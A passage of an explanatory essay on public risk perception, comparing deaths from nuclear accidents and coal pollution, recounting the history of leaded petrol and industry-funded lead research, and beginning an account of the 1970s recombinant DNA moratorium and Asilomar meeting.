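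Most of the spread comes from the choice of how many people to include and what to assume about small doses. The best evidence on radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, many of whom received large doses all at once. The linear no-threshold model extends that evidence to small doses by assuming that risk is proportional to dose, so 1,000 people who each get a dose of 1 would have as many radiation-induced cancers as ten people who each get 100. If the model is right, the 16,000 deaths are real, but nobody will ever be able to identify them among hundreds of millions of other cancers. If very small doses are harmless, most of those deaths will not happen. Because of this uncertainty, UNSCEAR has declined to publish a projection.

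After the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed to notify each other of future accidents, and engineers modified the remaining Soviet reactors of the same type. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their government closed the country's nuclear plants. Greek doctors estimated that fear of radiation led about 2,500 women in Greece to end wanted pregnancies, although the fallout there was far too light to endanger them.

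### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 caused more than 22,000 deaths in Japan, according to Newsday (2026). The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down during the earthquake, but their fuel kept giving off heat. The tsunami destroyed the power supply for cooling, and three cores melted. About 160,000 people left their homes because of the radiation, and Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026) still listed 22,625 evacuees in May 2026.

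Nobody has tied a death among the public to radiation from the plant. Japan's labour ministry accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as work-related in 2018, but that was a decision about compensation and did not establish the cause. A 2012 projection by John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson, which also relied on the linear model, estimated 130 eventual deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. UNSCEAR expects no detectable rise in cancer. The outcome differed from Chernobyl's partly because the authorities moved people early and kept contaminated food from reaching them, and partly because the wind happened to blow much of the release out to sea.

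Nuclear power had supplied over 30% of Japan's electricity, but by May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Two at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and the first reactor to restart under new safety rules did so in August 2015. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and set closing dates for the rest.

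### Deaths per unit of electricity

To estimate deaths from coal, researchers measure or estimate what leaves the chimneys, then use a weather model to work out how much extra fine-particle pollution people in each place breathe. The added risk for each unit of pollution comes from long-running studies that compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. Multiplying the risk by the population gives deaths per year, and dividing that by the electricity generated gives deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

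The best-known figures come from Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal causes 24.5 air-pollution deaths per TWh, with a range from about 6 to 98. More recent German numbers are similar. Winters's *The Unintended Consequences*, an infographic for an engineering magazine, shows 4,143 deaths a year from 160 TWh of lignite and 3,776 from 118 TWh of hard coal, or about 26 and 32 deaths per TWh. Both estimates depend on the same kind of pollution study, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

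For nuclear power, the answer depends on which deaths are counted. The world's reactors have produced very roughly 100,000 TWh since the 1960s, and the table divides several death totals by that figure. Three of the rows include 2,350 deaths that Japanese authorities certified as indirect results of the 2011 disaster in Fukushima Prefecture. Not all of these deaths were due to the reactors.

| What the count includes | Deaths | Deaths per TWh |
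|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl's two immediate deaths and 28 from radiation sickness | 30 | 0.0003 |
| 4,000 at Chernobyl, 2,350 indirect at Fukushima | 6,350 | 0.06 |
| 16,000 at Chernobyl, 130 from radiation and 2,350 indirect at Fukushima | 18,480 | 0.2 |
| 93,000 at Chernobyl, 1,100 from radiation and 2,350 indirect at Fukushima | 96,450 | 1 |
| German coal, air pollution only | | 26 to 32 |

Even with the highest figures in that table, coal is more than 25 times as deadly as nuclear power. The nuclear rows leave out uranium miners, many of whom died of lung cancer before mines had proper ventilation, and any future harm from waste. The coal row leaves out mining deaths and climate change. All the rows count the death of an 85-year-old the same as a child's, and fine particles kill mostly old people.

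The harm a coal plant does also depends on its filters and on how many people live downwind. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) attributed 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to particles from coal plants. Annual deaths fell from above 43,000 in the early years to about 1,600 by 2020, after plants had installed scrubbers or closed. Much of this harm could have been avoided with equipment that engineers already knew how to build.

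### The evacuation of Fukushima

Japanese law recognises "disaster-related deaths", in which someone later dies from injury, illness or the strain of displacement. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), the government's running count, lists 3,810 for the 2011 disaster up to the end of 2025. Fukushima Prefecture had 2,350 of these deaths, 2,112 of them among people over 65.

The tsunami hit the prefecture too, so some of these people would have died without a nuclear accident. The agency's tables help to separate the causes. About 91% of Fukushima's deaths are counted under the 12 municipalities that were wholly or partly under evacuation instructions. In neighbouring Miyagi, which the tsunami damaged far more heavily, 97% of the 932 deaths came within a year. In Fukushima 40% came after the first year, which fits an evacuation that lasted for years. A newspaper's tally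 of deaths linked specifically to the nuclear accident was lower, at 1,232 by March 2015.

None of these counts is very firm. Local committees certify a death only if the family applies for condolence money, as Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) explains, and the central government has set no uniform criteria. Yamamura, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Disaster-related deaths*, point out that an old person who lived alone and left no family may never be counted. A statistical model in *Examining the Indirect Death Surveillance System of The Great East Japan Earthquake* estimated 4,657 indirect deaths in the three worst-hit prefectures, compared with 3,784 reported, but also suggested overcounting in some of the evacuated villages.

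The best evidence on the effects of evacuation itself comes from nursing homes. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher...?*, studied three homes in Minamisoma, 20 to 30 km from the plant, whose residents left within two weeks of the accident. Over the next 90 days, the residents died at about eight times the rate before the accident. In two homes in nearby Soma where residents stayed, the rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, so the shock of the disaster caused part of the increase at the evacuated homes.

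The researchers compared the harm from evacuation and radiation in days of life lost. The 191 residents lost about 11,000 days to the hurried evacuation, or 58 each. If all the residents and staff had stayed and received 100 millisieverts in the first year, the top of the range that international guidance allows in an emergency, they would have lost a combined 5,800 days to radiation. At 20 millisieverts, they would have lost 1,100. If they had stayed for three months and then left in an orderly way, they would have lost 27 days to radiation.

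Panic does not explain all of this. The homes were outside the compulsory zone, and the staff left partly because they feared radiation and partly because they were running out of medicines. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, report the same of hospitals whose patients had been told to shelter indoors. They also describe modelling in which a release like that from one of the Fukushima reactors could give people within 30 km more than 100 millisieverts. Some evacuation was clearly right, but people moved the frailest patients with avoidable haste, before anything was ready to receive them. At three hospitals 43 patients died immediately after the move, and 17 more within three months.

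### Dearer electricity in Japan

Japan replaced its reactors with imported gas, oil and coal, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, asked whether the higher prices caused deaths. They used monthly data for 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Prices mostly rose more in regions that had depended heavily on reactors. Between January 2011 and December 2014 they rose 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, but only 15% in Chugoku, which had used very little nuclear power. Comparing cities over time let the researchers separate the effect of price from that of the weather or the national economy.

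Households used about 3% less electricity for each 10% rise in its price, and cut back more in winter than in summer. Cold kills mainly through heart disease and strokes. The researchers found that hours below freezing became deadlier when electricity cost more. They calculated that the price rise accounted for 320 of the 1,683 deaths a year from freezing temperatures in these cities, or 1,280 over four years. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, and scaling up to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths.

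Neidell and colleagues conclude that the price rise killed more people than the accident did. They count 1,362 deaths from the accident, made up of 130 projected radiation deaths and the newspaper's 1,232 from the evacuation. Their conclusion depends on the extrapolation, because the 1,280 deaths they estimated directly are slightly fewer. It holds only if the rest of Japan has similar winters to its biggest cities and responds to prices in the same way. Oil was also expensive in those years for reasons unrelated to Japan, and operators would have had to stop some reactors for inspection after such an earthquake even if the public had been calm, so fear cannot explain the whole price rise.

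The government also urged people to save power. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised deaths, mostly on very hot days when people left their air conditioners off. The Japan Times (2023) gives their estimate as about 7,710 premature deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of heat, and suggest that campaigns influence summer consumption more than prices do. The effect of power saving in the summer of 2011 is hard to isolate. *Heatstroke cases up as Japan saves electricity* (2011) reports three times as many heatstroke cases in June as the year before, but also the hottest late June in parts of the country since 1961. Comparing regions should correct for most of the effect of the weather. Still, two careful studies of the shutdown disagree about the season in which people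 died, so its total death toll remains quite uncertain.

### Germany's phase-out

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated how Germany's reactor closures affected its air quality. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, their 2019 working paper used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. The difference between that prediction and what happened is their estimate of the phase-out's effect.

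Germany lost an average of 53 TWh of nuclear output a year, according to Winters. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of that, lignite 6 and gas 8, and most of the rest came from abroad. Annual deaths from air pollution rose by over 1,100, from about 7,407 to 8,550, or around 21 for each TWh of nuclear power lost. The paper put the cost of the policy at $12.2 billion a year, over 70% of it from pollution. The journal version, published in 2022, lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

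Other estimates of total deaths differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, gives 5,800 avoidable deaths. The working paper's rate would produce that many in just over five years. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 24,000 by March 2026.

All of them depend on a guess about what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. Winters's figures include the same 175.8 TWh from renewables and other sources with and without the phase-out. Supporters of the policy would say that closing reactors created the political will and the market for wind and solar power, in which case the true cost is lower. Some of the closures would also have happened without Fukushima, though the 2011 alarm brought many forward. A German government had legislated for a phase-out in 2002, largely because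 of a movement that Chernobyl had strengthened, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident.

Similar results from elsewhere support the basic finding. Edson Severnini found that when the Tennessee Valley Authority shut its reactors over safety concerns in 1985, coal plants replaced the lost output, and birth weights fell where pollution increased most.

### Why coal smoke stayed quiet

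Coal smoke, like radon, kills people without any single event that draws attention to the deaths. Doctors cannot tell which heart attacks and strokes it caused, so victims' families cannot blame a particular power station. On the Oregon group's list of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked non-nuclear electric power 18th for risk and the experts ranked it ninth, although some of the raters may have been thinking of electric shocks.

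Lack of knowledge explains less of the difference in alarm than one might expect, because fine particles from coal also have many of the traits that make up the unknown factor. They are invisible and slow to act, and few people could say how they kill. But coal does not inspire dread, since people burned it in their own grates for centuries and it has no equivalent of the mushroom cloud. A reactor accident, by contrast, has high signal value, meaning that people take it as a warning of further harm.

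Coal smoke did cause alarm when it killed many people at once, as an accident can. In December 1952 a dense smog settled on London for five days, and officials soon attributed about 4,000 deaths to it. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later. Coal smoke continued to kill people after it became too thin to see, but those deaths drew much less notice.

### The case for the alarm

The accidents did reveal failings in how the plants were run. American investigators found that the operators had not been trained for what happened, and the Soviet crew did not know of a dangerous flaw in their own reactor. In 2008, engineers at the company that ran Fukushima calculated that a tsunami of over 15 metres was possible. The plant's defences were designed for less than six, but the company did not act on the calculation. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later called the disaster man-made.

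The official estimate of the risk of a meltdown was also probably too low. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and there have been three major accidents with melted cores, one of them involving three reactors. If the estimate had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 8%. The study covered only American designs, and three accidents are very few, but people who doubted the official figure in 1979 were not foolish. This is a reason to distrust operators and inspect reactors more strictly, but it does not show that a reactor is worse than the coal plant that would replace it.

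Public fear may also have kept nuclear power's death toll down. After Three Mile Island, the industry improved its training and control rooms, and it might have done less without public pressure. This effect is hard to verify, as with any warning people act on, because nobody can observe accidents that didn't happen. The claim is plausible for those reforms but much weaker for closing working reactors, because smoke from the coal burned in their place does measurable harm.

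A stronger objection to the death counts is that the worst case has not happened. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario for the prime minister in which the crew had to abandon the Fukushima plant and people as far away as Tokyo might need or want to leave. A record of only three accidents is little guide to a fourth, which might be far worse.

At the German figure of 21 deaths for each TWh of lost nuclear output, 100,000 TWh corresponds to about 2.1 million deaths. For reactors to have been as deadly as the mix that replaced them in Germany, each of the three accidents would have had to kill about 700,000 people, more than seven times Greenpeace's estimate for Chernobyl. Deaths are not the only loss, since a nuclear accident can empty towns for a decade and coal smoke does not. That is a good reason to build reactors away from cities and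 to insist on strong containment. But coal also has a tail risk through its contribution to climate change, which this comparison leaves out.

### Public support up to 2026

Fukushima barely changed American opinion of nuclear power. Support was 57% just before the accident and 57% a year later. It did not fall to 44% until 2016, when energy was cheap. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reported that support was back up to 61% in 2025, one point below the record set in 2010. In March 2026, 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019 (Gallup, 2026).

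Support for nuclear power seems to depend more on concern about energy supply than on the safety record, which hardly changed over those years. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specialises in nuclear power, found that support is higher among people who see energy as a more serious problem. Support also differs by party, though less than it does for other fuels. Pew Research Center found that 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favour expanding nuclear power, with the Democrats' share up 15 points since 2020.

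People remain warier of a reactor near their homes. Gallup's 2026 poll found 53% against a plant in their area and 45% in favour, compared with 63% against and 34% in favour in 2001. Gallup also found seven in ten Americans opposed to a local AI data centre, more than its polls have ever found opposed to a local nuclear plant.

Japan's government abandoned its nuclear phase-out plan in 2022 and is now pressing for more reactor restarts. *Evolving Public Awareness of Radiation in Post-Disaster Japan* (Takamura, 2026) reports a May 2024 survey of 5,257 adults. Residents of Fukushima Prefecture knew more about radiation than other Japanese people did and, unlike in earlier studies, thought it less of a danger to health. Their knowledge may have calmed them. The most frightened people may also have moved away, since most of the remaining evacuees now live outside the prefecture.

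## Leaded petrol, a large harm that stayed quiet

Lead from car exhausts, like coal smoke, spread its harm thinly across whole populations, so no victim could identify the cause. Unlike coal, leaded petrol was new, and its first years on sale brought deaths, frightened headlines and accurate warnings from well-known scientists. The alarm lasted less than two years, and nobody seriously challenged the product again for almost forty years.

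In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead stopped a gallon of petrol from "knocking", or igniting at the wrong moment in the engine. Engines could then run at higher compression and get more power from the same fuel. Alcohol also prevented knock, and two months earlier Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% of it. Lead was much cheaper, at about a penny a gallon. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, quotes Midgley's calculation that General Motors could take a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents on each gallon. Sales began in February 1923. The next year General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey worked together to sell the additive through a company called Ethyl, whose name did not include the word "lead".

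Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, traced the government's response to early warnings through letters in the US National Archives. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A director at the service advised against a government study, because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the companies about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

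### The deaths of 1924

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five men died of lead poisoning after working in Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead unit at Bayway, New Jersey. The additive severely poisoned another 35 of the 49 people who worked there, causing tremors, palsies or hallucinations. Men had already died at the plant in Dayton and at DuPont's works in Deepwater, New Jersey. Workers at Deepwater called their building the House of the Butterflies, because poisoned colleagues snatched at imaginary insects. Rosner and Markowitz's figures add up to at least 11 deaths at the three sites, and Kovarik's to at least 19.

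New York's newspapers ran front-page stories about the "looney gas" and men in straitjackets. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published reassuring results from animals that had breathed exhaust fumes. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the contract let Ethyl approve any manuscript before publication. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up. Newspapers differed in how much of this dispute they showed the public. Kovarik found that the conservative *New York Times* quoted industry sources 30% more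 often than the liberal *World*, while the *World* quoted university scientists 50% more often than the *Times*.

### The conference and the return to sale

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a one-day conference on leaded petrol in Washington for more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every driver would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

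Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, attributes the decisive role to Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before. Kehoe promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said that nobody should discard so useful a material on the basis of opinion. This seemingly fair standard left the critics to prove their case. Even if the additive was harmful, sales would continue until somebody proved it, and almost all the data came from industry.

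Ethyl suspended sales that month, and Cumming appointed a committee of seven scientists. In about seven months, the committee examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Some were drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol for up to two years, some did the same jobs with ordinary petrol, and 61 worked in factories full of lead dust. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the product. It also warned that longer use might cause less obvious chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further studies. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice to leave the research to industry, and sales resumed in June.

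The committee's verdict is easier to defend than the response to it. Nobody in 1925 had measurements showing that exhaust harmed the public, and the members said plainly that their study could not settle the question. It included no children and was too short to reveal a slow poison. But newspapers and officials treated the failure to find harm as proof of safety, a mistake that Grandjean, in *Science for precautionary decision-making*, still finds common in environmental health.

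### Four decades of company research

Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors paid $130,000 to set up the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, with Kehoe as its director. He was also Ethyl's medical director, and the university paid him a dollar a year. He told the university's president that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. Until the 1960s, the additive's makers paid for nearly all the research on it.

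Kehoe first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant. He found lead in the excreta of both groups and concluded that some lead was natural and harmless. When critics pointed out that the comparison group worked in the same contaminated plant, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. They had lead in their bodies too, but there was also lead in their food and on their dishes. He argued from experiments on volunteers that the body excretes as much lead as it takes in, and he thought young children were safe below 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. These could have been honest mistakes, and in most fields a rival laboratory would have found them within a few years.

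Some independent evidence appeared in 1943, when the doctors Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord reported lasting learning and behaviour problems in children who had supposedly recovered from lead poisoning. But most of these children had eaten paint, and nobody looked for milder effects in children who only breathed exhaust.

Meanwhile, Kehoe's conclusions spread. A British government committee took advice from him and Cumming, and decided in 1930 that even policemen on traffic duty were safe. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission forbade competitors to call Ethyl petrol dangerous. By then at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. Refiners were adding more than 100,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1950s, and more than 270,000 tons by the early 1970s.

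### Patterson and Needleman

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. When he was using lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth, stray lead in his laboratory kept spoiling the measurements. He learned to work in extremely clean conditions and saw how much lead was everywhere else. In 1965 he estimated that Americans had at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their blood. City air contained over 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, about 2,000 times his estimate for air before industry.

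Patterson had shown that Kehoe's "normal" lead levels were merely typical, and that the people Kehoe used for comparison had also absorbed a great deal of lead. He had not shown that anyone was ill. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. But in 1966 a Senate committee heard both men, and from 1970 the federal government began funding researchers who did not depend on the industry.

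One of them was Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist who wanted to know whether lead harmed children with no symptoms. A blood test mainly shows exposure in recent weeks, so he collected baby teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. His team then tested the 58 children with the most lead in their teeth and 100 of those with the least, without telling the examiners which group each child was in. The team reported in 1979 that the high-lead children scored about 4.5 points lower on IQ, after allowing for differences in parents' IQ, education and other factors. They also did worse on tests of attention and language. Teachers rated the behaviour of 2,146 children, and the proportions they described as distractible and disorganised rose with each higher level of lead.

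Such a study cannot completely rule out other differences between the families, and teeth do not show whether the lead came from paint or petrol. Two psychologists who had advised companies in a lead pollution case accused Needleman of misconduct in 1991. Federal investigators found errors but no misconduct. Better evidence came in 2005, when Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies that followed children from an early age. A rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about six IQ points, and the next 10 micrograms with a smaller loss. The greatest harm per microgram was therefore at levels doctors had considered safe.

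### The end of leaded petrol

The American phase-out began with the Clean Air Act of 1970 rather than with alarm about children. The Act forced carmakers to reduce other pollutants, and General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, chose to do it with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered separate cuts in lead on health grounds in 1973, and Ethyl fought them in court until 1976. The last leaded petrol for American cars went off sale in the mid-1990s. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, contrasts the 2 years it took to put lead into petrol with the 60 it took to get it out.

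Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* includes accounts of how other countries acted. West Germany limited lead from 1972 on scientific advice, with little public pressure. In Britain, a public campaign changed policy. The government had ruled out lead-free petrol in 1981, but a well-funded group called CLEAR publicised the evidence on children's intelligence. In April 1983 a royal commission recommended lead-free petrol, and ministers, with an election approaching, agreed within half an hour. By then, West Germans were worried about dying forests and wanted catalytic converters. Together, the British and West German concerns led to a European directive in 1985.

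Poorer countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol. In 2010 Innospec, the successor to the main British manufacturer of the lead additive, admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, and stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### How much harm petrol did

People also absorbed lead from paint, pipes and food cans, so petrol's share has to be estimated. Between 1976 and 1980 American refiners halved the lead they used, and average blood lead fell by 37%. If petrol accounted for the whole fall, it had supplied about three-quarters of the lead in Americans' blood. That is probably an overestimate, because food companies were also giving up lead solder. In the late 1970s refiners around Turin switched to lead from an Australian mine with a distinctive mix of isotopes,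 which let researchers trace about a quarter of the lead in Turin adults' blood to local petrol. This figure probably understates petrol's share, since it leaves out older petrol lead that had already settled in soil and bones.

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from all sources had cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each. If petrol's share was between a quarter and three-quarters, petrol cost them roughly 200 million to 600 million of those points. The accuracy of these figures also depends on how well the researchers reconstructed blood lead levels from before the first national surveys. Needleman and Gee report that the fall in American blood lead raised average IQ by five or six points, but an economic study they cite, by Scott Grosse and colleagues, put the gain at 2.2 to 4.7.

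Lead also raises blood pressure and damages arteries. In 2018 Lanphear and colleagues, who had followed 14,289 American adults for about two decades, attributed about 256,000 US cardiovascular deaths a year to lead. The Global Burden of Disease project attributes about 1.5 million deaths worldwide in 2021 to lead, nearly all of them cardiovascular. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million for 2019, with a range of 2.3 million to 8.3 million. Their figure is higher mainly because they also counted harm to the heart that doesn't come from raised blood pressure. All these estimates depend on researchers having separated the effects of lead from those of poverty and smoking, which often accompany it.

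Nobody has reliably worked out petrol's share of the cardiovascular deaths attributed to lead. Older adults still carry lead from petrol in their bones, but much of today's exposure comes from battery recycling, glazed pots and contaminated spices. *The Ethyl Controversy* (Kovarik, 1993), a dissertation with a later introduction, cites a 2010 UN assessment that put the toll of leaded petrol at close to 1.1 million deaths a year. That figure was a rough extrapolation, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the handful of factory deaths that made front-page news.

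### Why the alarm faded

The 1924 alarm was about men who went mad within days of breathing a concentrated chemical. Once the companies made their factories safer, the deaths largely stopped and newspapers had nothing more to report. Exhaust harmed people without causing such events. A loss of five IQ points is too small for a parent to notice. Across a population, it raises the share scoring below 70 from about 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1.0%. Only a researcher with thousands of test results could see that change.

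Drivers also liked leaded petrol because it gave their cars more power, and almost every filling station sold it under a harmless-sounding name. As early as November 1924, a *New York Times* editorial called the case for keeping it "scientific" and the case against it "sentimental". People later forgot the dispute. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the same newspaper described the ordinance as the first of its kind, although it had reported New York's ban in the 1920s.

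These features made the harm easy to overlook, but the industry's control of research did more to keep it hidden. Attenuation, the muting of a serious risk, usually happens when somebody drops or plays down existing information. Tobacco companies, for instance, had to cast doubt on other people's studies. For decades hardly anyone else studied Ethyl's product, so the company seldom had to do this, and journalists had few independent findings to report or play down.

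Kehoe's standard of proof made this worse, because meeting it required a large and difficult study. An 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference in average IQ takes about 220 children in each of two groups. One group must also have had little exposure to lead, and by the 1950s the United States had few such children.

Officials can play down part of a hazard without any pressure from the industry, as the Environmental Protection Agency did in 1984 with ethylene dibromide (EDB), a fumigant that causes cancer in laboratory animals. When traces from farm use turned up in groundwater and cake mix, there was a national scare, and the agency banned most farm uses. It concentrated on food and water rather than the air, which also contained EDB because manufacturers added it to leaded petrol to carry lead deposits out of engines through the exhaust.

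Kasperson and colleagues give no figures for the different exposures, so the case does not prove that EDB in the air was the greater danger. The agency was also about to cut the lead allowed in petrol by some 90%, and may have expected the EDB in exhaust to disappear with it. Still, people who feared EDB in their muffins had been breathing it near petrol pumps for decades.

### Lead and the theory of dread

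Lead in exhaust had several of the traits that the rating studies link to fear. People could not choose whether to breathe it. It was invisible, slow to act and poorly understood, and it harmed children most. If these traits were enough to cause alarm, leaded petrol would have been among the most feared products of the century.

The two-factor model can explain part of the failure. Exposure to lead from petrol was involuntary, but that is only one part of the dread factor, and the lead could not cause a sudden catastrophe. Slovic's 1987 map of 81 hazards included lead from cars, which people had rated near the middle on dread and somewhat towards the unknown end. Since dread affects public concern more than the unknown factor does, the model would predict only moderate concern.

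Psychology cannot explain why alarm about leaded petrol changed over time. Exposure to lead in exhaust was as involuntary and invisible in 1950 as in 1925 or 1983, yet it caused alarm in 1925 and again in Britain in 1983, and almost none in between. The difference was what people had heard. In the 1920s they read about madness and death, and in the 1980s about damaged children, but in 1950 the experts they relied on were telling them that lead was natural. Risk ratings also partly reflect such messages, since people cannot dread a harm they have never heard about. Psychology helps to explain how people respond to a warning, but whether they get one depends on who does the research and who pays for it.

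Independent researchers eventually studied lead heavily, but mostly after exposure had fallen. Grandjean counted nearly 9,000 links to lead in environmental journals from 2000 to 2009, the second-highest count for any chemical. Thirteen widely used chemicals that the US government considered most in need of study had 352 links in total, and five of them had none.

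## Genetic engineering, from the 1975 Asilomar meeting to modified food

The biologists who learned to combine genes from different species in the early 1970s warned about their own work before it had hurt anyone, whereas the makers of leaded petrol spent forty years assuring people that nobody had proved any harm. Most of the biologists stopped worrying within about five years, as evidence of safety accumulated. In the late 1990s European shoppers rejected food made with the same technology, and similar evidence did far less to reassure them.

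### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources that scientists have joined together. Talbot describes the basic method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, outside their main chromosome. A scientist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme and mixes it with DNA cut from another organism, such as a frog. Some loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientist puts the loops back into bacteria, which copy them each time they divide. A bacterium usually gains one gene or less, in addition to the thousands it already has.

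In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He might then have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, phoned him to object. Berg asked other colleagues, found he could not rule out a danger, and postponed that part of the work. In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

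In the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new combinations of antibiotic resistance. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They feared that *E. coli* might carry such genes into people and pass them to other bacteria, but admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had as much to lose from a delay as anyone. This made the warning more credible, as it does when AI researchers warn about their own field. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium.

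### Asilomar and the American rules

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a day-by-day account. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the panel that had proposed the strictest rules how many of them had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted "biological containment", which meant working only with microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

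On the last morning, Berg called a vote on a statement that most work should go ahead with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments. They applied only to institutions that took federal money.

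The precautions worried people who had never heard of the research. Time's *Doomsday* describes newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject before Asilomar and printed scare headlines after it. A voluntary halt is a strong signal of danger, since outsiders may reasonably infer that scientists would not stop their own work without good reason. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA in 1977, though none became law.

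### The hearings in Cambridge

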